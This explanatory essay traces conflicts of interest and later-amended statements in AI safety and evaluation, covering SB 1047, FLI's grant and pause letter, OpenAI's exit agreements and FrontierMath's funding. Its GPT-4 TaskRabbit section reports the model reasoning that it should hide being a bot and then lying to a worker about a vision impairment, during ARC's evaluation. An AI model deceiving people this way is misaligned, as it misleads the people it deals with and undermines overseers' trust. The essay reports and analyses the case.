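The dispute over Dan Hendrycks took place in California, and the remedy came less than a week after the objection. Hendrycks runs CAIS, the nonprofit that FTX's lawyers had pursued. In 2024 its lobbying arm was one of three co-sponsors of SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have set safety duties for developers of the largest AI models and required them to hire outside auditors. The state Senate had already passed it by 32 votes to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection,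 *SB 1047*, 2024).

Hendrycks also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing and securing AI systems and launched publicly on 16 July 2024. Three days later Pirate Wires (2024), an online publication covering technology and politics, pointed out that he was helping to promote a bill that might create customers for his business. It wrote that the company's tools "seem positioned" to supply the sort of data the bill's audits would need, and that he "could have" a significant conflict of interest.

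How much say Hendrycks had over the bill was disputed. Pirate Wires quoted a representative of the lobbying arm who described its role as technical advice and said that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, credited the three co-sponsors with much of its detail. Hendrycks had defended the bill's provisions at length online and testified for it before the Assembly's Judiciary Committee on 2 July, two weeks before Gray Swan's launch. Lawmakers at the hearing would therefore have known of his interest in the company only if he or someone else had told them.

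Gray Swan (2024) replied on 25 July that it took no position on SB 1047, was not a compliance auditor and would not become one. It said its products were meant for AI developers of every size and that it would not design them to meet the bill's auditing requirements. The company was very young and could have changed these plans if the bill had become law and large developers had asked for its help. But the statement also announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity.

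Hendrycks's divestment from Gray Swan was a much stronger remedy than disclosure, because it ended his financial interest in the company and nobody had to work out how far to discount his advice. He had been advising legislators, so he had a conflict even under the narrower definition that Bosten and Kleinberg use. He kept his connection with the company, and a founder can want his old firm to do well without owning any of it. He was also a safety adviser to Elon Musk's AI company xAI, for a symbolic salary of one dollar and no equity.

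Astral Codex Ten put the equity Hendrycks gave away at about $20 million, but this is a rough guess because a stake in a newly launched, unlisted company has no market price. The blog blamed the whole affair on "trolls", though at least one reader was not convinced. It also took the sacrifice as evidence that Hendrycks could not be bought. That may well be true, but it doesn't make the people who raised the conflict trolls. They had identified a real financial interest in a pending bill, and he gave it up within days.

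Some critics kept citing the episode against the bill's supporters, and Fortune (2024) recounted it as late as November. Most opposition to SB 1047 had other grounds. Critics including the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would stifle innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so it is not known whether its audits would have brought Gray Swan any business.

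## 2023 and 2024: public statements that were later amended

Gray Swan took six days to answer its critics. Other organisations answered theirs just as fast in 2023 and 2024, and then had to amend their statements. Some of the first statements contained hasty errors that a day's checking would have caught. Others were true but left out a fact that readers needed. A few did not match the organisation's own documents. A hasty error is much easier to forgive than a false denial, but outsiders often can't easily tell them apart, because anyone caught in a false denial has a reason to call it an oversight.

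### The Future of Life Institute and Nya Dagbladet

In August 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaigning nonprofit that Musk had helped to fund, told a Swedish foundation in a signed letter that it intended to give it a grant. VICE World News reported the amount as $100,000. The foundation shared its leadership with Nya Dagbladet, a small online newspaper. That autumn FLI looked more closely and found that the newspaper endorsed "ethnopluralism", a far-right doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. FLI rejected the grant in November.

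On 15 December Expo, a Swedish magazine that investigates the far right, asked the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about the proposal. FLI replied the same day that it would not fund it. Expo published its article on 13 January 2023, and by 16 January FLI's president, Max Tegmark, had posted a longer response on the Effective Altruism Forum. In it, FLI wrote that it had given the newspaper Nya Dagbladet and its affiliates "zero funding and zero support of any kind". FLI called Expo's headline clickbait, pointed out that the Swedish government had given the newspaper $30,000 in 2021, and made "no apologies" for engaging with people across the political spectrum. It said only one thing about its own part in the affair, which was that it had at first been positive about the proposal.

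FLI had not mentioned the letter, although Expo had a copy, or that Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for the newspaper. Forum users worked out the family tie from one of Tegmark's tweets and a Swedish Wikipedia article. The letter makes the claim of "zero support of any kind" hard to defend, because a new foundation can show such a letter to officials and other donors even if no money follows.

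FLI amended its account twice. On 16 January it added a dated paragraph condemning Nazi groups outright and expressing regret that it had not understood the newspaper sooner. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) acknowledged the letter, admitted that FLI's first vetting had been insufficient and answered the question about the brother. Readers therefore got the main missing fact five days after Expo's article and about a month after Expo first asked.

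FLI had good reasons for the delay: Tegmark's mother had died on the day Expo first wrote, the treasurer was on maternity leave and the secretary was abroad for two weeks. These reasons explain less well why the first response left out FLI's own letter. Whoever wrote the response had time to look up a Swedish press subsidy, and FLI did not need to research its own letter, so the omission was not simply an error of haste. The evidence does not show whether FLI meant to hide the letter or thought that a non-binding letter about a rejected grant was irrelevant.

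The word "offer" remained in dispute. VICE reported that FLI had offered the grant and then revoked the agreement, and on 19 January FLI added another dated note saying that no agreement had ever existed. It described a seven-step process in which it decides to make a grant at the third step, tells the applicant at the fourth, makes further checks at the fifth and sends a contract at the sixth. FLI counted only the contract as an offer, though most people would also use the word for a letter saying that a funder intended to pay them. The forum user who had started the discussion nevertheless withdrew the claim that FLI had confirmed a grant, and explained each retraction in a footnote.

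Tegmark wrote that the newspaper had never paid his brother anything, and FLI added that the application requested no funds for him. These statements address the financial concern, but a sibling who writes for an applicant's newspaper is still a personal tie, and FLI did not say whether Tegmark had stayed out of the decision. Open Philanthropy had omitted the same kind of information from its OpenAI grant page. FLI promised to ask unfamiliar organisations for more information about their people and history before going beyond the early steps of the grant process.

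### The pause letter's false signatures

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter dated 22 March 2023 that called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Before the press embargo lifted, the names of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates appeared at the top of the list of signatories. FLI's vice-president, Anthony Aguirre, told Pirate Wires by email that both signatures were fake, and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it found out.

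More false names turned up after publication. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which draws on the *Guardian*, lists Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among some 1,800 signatures. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he did not support the letter. FLI then stopped displaying new names until its checks had caught up, and told readers it had directly verified the names near the top of the list.

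This was a clear error of haste. FLI had opened the signature form to the public without checking who filled it in. The people named could expose the mistake with one tweet, and correcting it took days. A false signature from Altman at the top of the list might have helped the campaign briefly, but nothing suggests that FLI knew about it.

Other complaints about the letter concerned judgement. It cited 12 pieces of research, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* describes objections from some of the experts cited. Citing researchers does not imply that they endorse the letter, so FLI had no false statement to withdraw, though it could have avoided some of the anger by asking them first.

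Musk's signature was genuine, but he did not disclose that he was setting up xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, at about the time he signed. A pause on systems beyond GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while a newcomer caught up. OpenAI's lawyer asked him about the omission in 2026, during the trial of his lawsuit against the company. According to Robertson (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, he answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories. But people took notice of the letter because of who had signed it. FLI may not have known about xAI. Better identity checks would not have revealed it, so FLI would have had to ask signatories to declare their interests, as medical journals ask their authors to do.

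### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a system card, a document describing how the company had tested the model. ARC, Christiano's nonprofit, contributed some of the tests to find out whether the model could acquire money, copy itself and resist being shut down. One example in the card became famous. GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal this, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. Two days after the release, Boing Boing (2023) retold these as the steps GPT-4 "took".

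ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, a six-page transcript with commentary from ARC's evaluation team, describes how a person carried out many of GPT-4's actions. The model had no browser, so it wrote commands such as "click on Log in". A researcher followed them by hand, described the resulting page in text and was, by the team's own account, fairly forgiving when a command was unclear. The idea of hiring somebody came from the model's opening instructions, which stated that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted an account with 2Captcha, a paid service that solves them, and that its task was to hire a human to open one. The researchers also gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it.

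The worker opened the account within minutes. GPT-4 then tried to log in to check it and met another CAPTCHA. It proposed delegating the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would not have worked. The researcher deleted the model's reasoning and wrote instead that the TaskRabbit worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model sent the worker a screenshot, got an answer and met a second puzzle. The worker asked about robots only at this point. The CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted the second solution. The researcher stopped the test to avoid bothering the worker further, so the model never got into the account.

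The fuller account does not change the fact that GPT-4 lied. Nobody told it to hide what it was or suggested the vision impairment. In *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, the blogger thinkingaides argues that a fair researcher would have ended the test after the first success, and that GPT-4 lied only because the researcher pushed on. The researcher's prompting did lead to the situation in which GPT-4 lied, but the researcher did not write its reply. The fuller account does undermine the popular picture of a model that came up with a plan, hired a human and got past the barrier on its own.

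ARC's team said it had allowed help with seemingly trivial obstacles to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. That is a sensible aim for a safety test, provided readers know about the help. The system card included ARC's overall finding that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself autonomously, but this finding got much less press coverage than the model's lie.

The full transcript became available about five months after the card, when ARC Evals released its first public report. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, had already used a shorter account on ARC's website to question the popular version of the story. For the new report, the team no longer helped models that got stuck and intervened only when a model refused a task. ARC deserves credit for publishing material that made its best-known result less impressive, but the amendment came in a separate document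 that few readers of the original story saw.

The first version left out the human help. The omission suited both organisations because it made OpenAI look candid about a powerful product and ARC's subject look urgent. ARC wrote that the example had received more attention than it expected, which is consistent with a careless choice of excerpt. There is no evidence that either organisation cut the human help on purpose.

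### What METR had not audited

The same tests led to a second misunderstanding, about ARC's role. ARC's evaluation team became a separate nonprofit, METR, and some people came to believe it had audited GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude. In 2024, about a year after the GPT-4 card, METR wrote on the Alignment Forum that it had audited neither. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations and said they had not provided meaningful oversight.

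One reason was that METR worked under nondisclosure agreements, so it had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Another was that nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect whether a model was released. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation and had no formal arrangement with any company for future tests. The companies had given it non-public access and free computing credits, a benefit in kind.

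OpenAI disclosed in the March 2023 system card that ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never saw the final version. That version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, both of which were relevant to the abilities ARC was testing. OpenAI also listed the experiments ARC would still need to run before anyone could make a reliable judgement. A careful reader could tell from this that ARC had not done an audit, but not that ARC would have had to keep quiet about an alarming finding if OpenAI disagreed.

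METR clarified, without being forced to by a journalist or a leaked document, that it had never intended to claim it was an auditor. It could quote its own website, which already described the tests as informal, so the clarification corrected other people's impression more than any wrong statement of its own. The misunderstanding had benefited both METR, which looked more powerful than it was, and the companies, which looked more closely supervised. By ending it, METR gave up some prestige but also protected itself from blame if a model it had "audited" later did harm. Still, a year was a long time to leave readers with the impression that an independent organisation had approved GPT-4. METR has since published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, beginning in October 2025, and has adopted written rules on conflicts of interest.

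### OpenAI's exit agreements

In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published in Vox on 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI made departing staff sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Even mentioning the promise was a breach. People who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which might be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, said he had given up a huge sum to avoid signing.

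OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Altman conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised, repeated that the company had never used it, and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

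Four days after Altman's apology, Vox published company documents. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds employees' equity, and several passages in them let OpenAI take back vested shares or block their sale. Kwon had signed a letter telling departing staff in plain language that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their shares. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for more time that spring, OpenAI warned by email that refusing to sign "could impact your equity". Another employee, who hired a lawyer, received new papers that dropped the threat to cancel his shares but would have excluded him from future share sales, often the only chance to cash them in.

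The documents contradict some of OpenAI's statements more than others. None of them shows that the company ever cancelled a person's shares, so the spokesperson's first sentence may have been literally true. It was still a misleading answer, because the company had been telling people the opposite when they left. Gizmodo wrote that the papers suggest Altman knew about the provision. They prove that he signed it, but chief executives sign many legal documents and he may not have read these. In that case, he should not have been so surprised. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether his claim conflicted with his signature. Kwon's position is harder to defend, since his name was on a letter that stated the condition outright. Carelessness could still explain this, but by his own account the company had known for a month and had not told the former staff affected.

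OpenAI changed its policy within a week of Piper's article. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May the company told former employees it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from their non-disparagement clauses, except where the clauses were mutual. It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers. In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for offering few details, though confidentiality agreements would limit what they could disclose.

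### Anthropic's "unclear" agreements

That summer Habryka, the head of Lightcone, wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had also asked people to sign secret promises not to criticise it. In July an Anthropic co-founder replied in the same discussion that the company had never tied such promises to vested equity, but had routinely put them into severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic now thought this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the clauses since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point".

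People who had seen the agreements objected to the word "unclear". Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, published the text of his, in which both sides agreed to keep its "terms and existence" confidential. That wording is clear and contradicted the co-founder's statement, at least for Nanda's agreement. Anthropic then grudgingly corrected the record, saying that it was not denying it had ever offered confidential agreements. The co-founder may not have known about them when he first wrote, as one former employee suggested.

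Anthropic's practice was milder than OpenAI's. Nanda had received a cash payment and had no equity to lose, Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him, and the clause bound both sides and exempted disclosures protected by British whistleblowing law. When he asked, the company released him from both the promise and the duty to keep it secret. He then had little criticism of the company. However, Anthropic had been rewriting its contracts for about a month before it told the public, and it had not disclosed its own secret clauses during the OpenAI controversy in May.

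### Why secret clauses matter to safety groups

Evaluators and government institutes hire from AI companies because few other people know how the models work. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) estimated that more than 500 former OpenAI employees might have signed the non-disparagement agreement. Its list included people then working at Apollo Research and at the British and American AI safety institutes. Christiano was by then head of safety at the American institute. Byline Times had earlier asked the British government about him, without success. The list showed only who might have signed, and its compilers removed several names after those people said that they had never signed or had been released.

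People can declare an ordinary conflict of interest, but a secret clause forbids them from doing so. A new employer cannot decide whether to keep someone away from work on OpenAI if that person may not reveal the clause. Selling the shares does not end the promise, which lasts for life. When an evaluator says nothing critical about a company, readers cannot tell whether the evaluator found nothing to criticise or is bound by a contract not to criticise it.

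Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, commented under the post that she too had signed the secret agreement when she left OpenAI. In 2023 she sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work, having pledged in 2021 to give away 80% of the proceeds. She would have sold sooner, but OpenAI allowed sales only occasionally, so she may still have held shares when her team tested GPT-4. She said that fear of losing money had never influenced her, and that she had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. The agreement probably still had some effect, because she wanted companies to see her as someone who keeps agreements and can be trusted with confidential information.

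Barnes thought other pressures did more than secret clauses to discourage criticism. Ordinary confidentiality agreements cover anything a person saw inside a company, and a company can punish critics informally, for example by collaborating less or by making life harder for their colleagues.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the post exaggerated the danger and read the contract too broadly. He disclosed that he had signed it too and still had a financial interest in the company. He argued that evaluators already avoid disparaging companies because they want to look impartial, and that OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had sued an evaluator. He is probably right that few people felt constrained day to day. But the clause matters most on the rare occasion when an evaluator has to say something damaging, and the evaluator's personal stake in keeping quiet would then be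 secret. Hilton accepted that such an agreement does more harm the more credible the person is.

OpenAI's releases were also less consistent than its announcements suggested. Some former staff got an email releasing them from their promise not to criticise the company, while others were told only that OpenAI did not intend to enforce it. Barnes pointed out that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. One person who had been released found that he was still barred from mentioning that the promise had existed, and had to ask permission to say he was free of it. The post therefore invited everyone who was free to criticise OpenAI to say so publicly, which would make the others' silence more informative. Piper, who had spoken to many former employees, was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone it said it would.

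Google DeepMind now faces a similar dispute. In November 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*, its researchers protested against contracts that ban criticism for life. Google answered that it does not apply the ban to former employees and has already changed the contracts for new employees. The researchers also want it to change the old contracts, because a former employee who joins an evaluator would otherwise have to trust Google not to apply the ban.

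## November 2024 to 2025: FrontierMath, a benchmark whose sponsor was not named

In 2024 a contract with OpenAI kept Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and tests how capable new models are, from naming the company as its sponsor. On 8 November 2024 Epoch launched FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the problems and owned them, but the public and many of the mathematicians who had written them did not know this.

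### Why the problems had to be secret

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the benchmark as the work of more than 60 mathematicians, who wrote new problems and kept them unpublished. Each problem has an answer that a computer can check, such as a very large whole number, and that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. Epoch tested six leading models, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. The best models already scored above 90% on two older mathematics tests.

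Language models learn from text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a problem and its solution, a model may repeat the answer without being able to work it out, and its score is then a poor measure of its ability. Keeping the problems unpublished prevents this.

A developer that holds the problems can still benefit from them without training on them. It can grade dozens of experimental versions of a model against the answers and keep whichever does best, which partly fits the finished model to the test. A good private measure of mathematical ability also helps the developer decide which research ideas to pursue, an advantage its competitors don't have. So readers need to know who holds the answers, as well as whether the problems are public.

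### How OpenAI's role came out

Epoch launched the benchmark in November without OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. Epoch had asked before the launch but did not get permission until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, up from 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* describes this as a footnote in the paper's fifth update. "Support" could have meant anything from advice to free use of a model, and the line gave readers no indication that OpenAI had the solutions to the problems.

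In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that the contributing mathematicians had not been told who sponsored the benchmark. The contractor said most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work. They had signed confidentiality agreements to keep the problems from leaking. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open, especially with the mathematicians. The press reported the story within days. The headline of Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, on OpenAI's presentation of o3. OpenAI had not yet answered Meyer's question about whether it had used FrontierMath to train the model.

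The apology also needed correcting. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch had a set of problems "unseen-by-OpenAI" that let it check models independently. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing this set and could not vouch for OpenAI's score until it had used the set. He promised a test in which OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure" to the problems and, as Montti reported in Search Engine Journal, called it "airtight". Soon afterwards, Epoch published a fuller account, in which it disclosed that OpenAI would receive these problems too, though without the solutions. The test would therefore not be airtight, because a company that has the problems can pay mathematicians to solve them.

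### What the contract allowed

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them. It also has the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch withheld. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Although OpenAI could not block the publication of a poor score, it could study problems that its rivals would first see in the test.

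These terms are better than their secrecy would lead one to expect. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, trust in a study rose when a company supplied the data and gave up the right to review the results, which is close to what OpenAI had done. Epoch might therefore have lost little by publishing the terms at the start. However, a sponsor that also competes on the test is a harder case than those in the survey.

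Besiroglu blamed the contract for the silence, and he was partly right. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. But Epoch AI later acknowledged that the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for their work. It had told some of the mathematicians this, without naming the company, but not the others. Even without the name, someone who objected to helping AI companies could have used that information to turn down the work.

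Epoch could also have waited to launch FrontierMath until it had permission to name its sponsor. It gave no contractual reason for not explaining who owned the problems in the month after 20 December, when it was free to name OpenAI. OpenAI is partly to blame because it gave permission only when it had a record to announce, though it may just have wanted to keep its plans confidential. Readers had six weeks to come to see FrontierMath as a neutral test before they learned that OpenAI was involved.

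The weakest safeguard concerned training. Besiroglu said that Epoch had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that the company would not train its models on the material. Epoch's fuller account details ownership and access but omits this agreement. A written promise would have been easier to enforce but hardly easier to check, because outsiders can't see what goes into a model's training. The promise as Besiroglu described it also covered only training, so OpenAI could have kept it and still used the problems to choose between versions of a model. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development at all. If true, that rules out both uses for o3, but the only support for it is OpenAI's own statement. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, still calls the o3 result "somewhat controversial"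 because of OpenAI's funding and access.

### Why o3 scored lower in Epoch's test

On 18 April 2025, after OpenAI had released o3, Epoch published its own results, in which the model scored about 10%. In *OpenAI’s o3*, Crouse (2025) compared this with the 25% that OpenAI had announced in December and pointed out that both the model and the test had changed in between.

The gap is weak evidence that OpenAI cheated. OpenAI held the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's test as well, so if o3 had memorised the answers, the released version would probably have reproduced many of them when Epoch tested it, inflating that score too.

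There are more ordinary explanations for the drop. The December model was a pre-release version. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou, who works at OpenAI, said the company had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have given the model more computing time per problem or a more powerful scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. OpenAI also ran its test on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The larger set is unlikely to account for the whole drop, because 25% of 180 problems is about 45 correct answers, and 45 out of 290 would still be about 16%.

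The scaffold and computing time could easily account for the rest. In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with the foundation's software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's o3 also scored lower after its release on the foundation's tests, which had nothing to do with Epoch's contract. The foundation found in 2025 that the released o3 did much worse than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

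OpenAI's announcement was still a poor guide to the product. An Epoch researcher noted that OpenAI had given two scores for o3, 10% or less and at least 25%, and that nobody outside the company knew what the higher one meant. The researcher was fairly sure that no customer could get that performance from the model. The higher score may have been an honest measure of what OpenAI could do in-house with a great deal of computing power, but most people took it to describe o3.

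A better way to look for misuse is to compare a model's score on problems whose solutions OpenAI holds with its score on the ones Epoch withheld, as Epoch has done for later models. By then FrontierMath had a main set (Tiers 1–3) and a harder set of research-level problems (Tier 4), which OpenAI had also commissioned. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

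| Model and problem set | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should have done better in the middle column. On Tier 4 they did much worse there, and Epoch reported "no evidence of over-fitting" for GPT-5.2 Pro. On Tiers 1–3 they did better, but Epoch found that neither difference was statistically significant for GPT-5.4 Pro.

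This is only partly reassuring. The withheld Tier 4 problems may be easier, which could hide a small advantage on the others, and 20 problems are too few to rule that out. Running other companies' models on both groups would help, because those companies have seen neither. The comparison also covers models released long after the dispute. Epoch's test in April 2025 used the released o3, so it could not confirm the December version's score.

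### Whether good benchmarks need company money

Epoch said in its defence that problems of this quality cost a lot, that it had approached several possible funders, and that OpenAI offered technical expertise as well as money. It added that working with industry sponsors gives a benchmark more influence. This defence has some merit, because OpenAI could have paid for a private test and told the public nothing, whereas Epoch's deal produced public scores for every major company's models.

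It is less clear how badly Epoch needed OpenAI's money. One outside estimate in January 2025, based on Epoch's job advertisements, put the cost of the benchmark between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch AI's *Funders*, its public list of income, shows that Coefficient Giving gave it $4.1 million in general support in April 2024. That money had to cover salaries and other research. Still, philanthropic donors could have afforded the benchmark, and Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had already paid for a pilot.

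Even if the money had to come from a company, OpenAI could have paid for FrontierMath without owning it or keeping its own name secret. Those conditions made the benchmark more useful to OpenAI but did not improve the problems. Epoch may not have had the bargaining power to refuse them in 2024. By 2026 it was creating mathematics benchmarks that it owned, though by then it was far better known.

The defence also doesn't cover the contributors. Some may have written problems hoping to give the world early warning of dangerous abilities, and ended up helping an AI company measure its progress. Others might have asked a company for more money than they would accept from a nonprofit. They couldn't take any of this into account because nobody had told them who the client was.

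### What Epoch promised and what it has done since

In its fuller account, Epoch promised to give contributors to future work access to information about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. Outsiders can check the second promise but not easily the first, which concerns private dealings with mathematicians.

Epoch's record on FrontierMath itself is mostly good. It now states on its results pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. According to the post on GPT-5.4, OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. On Tier 4, Epoch has withheld 20 of the 48 problems and their solutions from OpenAI, a stronger safeguard than the one it described in 2025. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) also repeats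 the disclosure beside its own chart.

Epoch has since added a conflict of interest statement to the bottom of the original launch announcement, without dating it or noting that it was absent in November 2024. The statement still has placeholders where the benchmark's version numbers should be.

Some evaluators limit the money they take from AI companies, but Epoch accepts it on condition that it keeps full editorial independence over anything it publishes. On its funding page, Epoch commits to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch disclosed that xAI had paid it and supplied computing credits for an evaluation of Grok 4. It then published a score of 2% on Tier 4 and explained that technical failures had affected 8 of the 48 problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how Epoch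 staff entered the Tier 4 problems into Google DeepMind's system themselves, so that the system's developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, with no limit on computing.

The page gives amounts for nearly every donation but none for company contracts, so readers can't tell what share of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI. Epoch says it may leave out contracts under $30,000. Donations from Coefficient Giving add up to about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so that it will have more money if AI becomes more important. It doesn't name the companies, though its published research could affect how investors see them.

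In January 2026 Epoch AI released a pilot of 14 unsolved mathematics problems. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* names the sponsor, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, in its first line. No company can hold the answers to unsolved problems in advance, which removes much of the earlier difficulty. Epoch sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and has committed to offering everyone the same terms. At the full launch in July, *About FrontierMath* stated that OpenAI was the only buyer so far and that Epoch alone owned the benchmark. OpenAI may again have had a tool that its competitors lacked, but this time they could buy it too, and Epoch had publicly disclosed OpenAI's purchase.

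Epoch has been less explicit about OpenAI's part in correcting FrontierMath. In 2024 it estimated that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. On 12 June 2026 it released a new version after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems, removed 12, dated the change and kept the old version available. Its funding page lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 work with OpenAI, but the new version's page repeats the general statement about OpenAI's funding without connecting the company with the audit. OpenAI's role matters because fixing or dropping a problem can change a competitor's score. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, so there is no sign that the audit favoured OpenAI.

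The latest benchmark leaves a question about computing costs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch ran five models with a budget of $300 per problem. Only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any of them, and it solved two. Epoch then gave that model alone more attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total to five, but said the extra solutions were not part of the benchmark score. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 in computing, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

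The announcement does not say who paid for the computing. It may have been Coefficient Giving, which had given Epoch $600,000 for computing in July. If OpenAI provided the computing free, this was a benefit in kind worth more than several of the donations on Epoch's funding page, and Epoch's January 2025 promise would require Epoch to disclose it.

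## 2025 and 2026: written rules on independence for AI evaluators

Epoch accepts money from AI companies as long as it controls what it publishes. METR, an evaluator, refuses the companies' money but uses their models extensively for free. Apollo Research, another evaluator, charges the companies for its work but restricts how they can pay.

### METR's free tokens

METR is funded mainly by donations. On its website, it lists foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters, and says it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It also earns a small amount by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

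That wording covers a company's employees but not its investors, so METR can't accept even a small donation from an Anthropic engineer but could apparently accept a large one from an outside shareholder. METR receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

METR takes free tokens from AI companies. A token is a short piece of text, and companies charge for their models by the number of tokens the models read and write. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all supplied METR with access and tokens. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so this benefit in kind also supports work unrelated to testing the donor's model.

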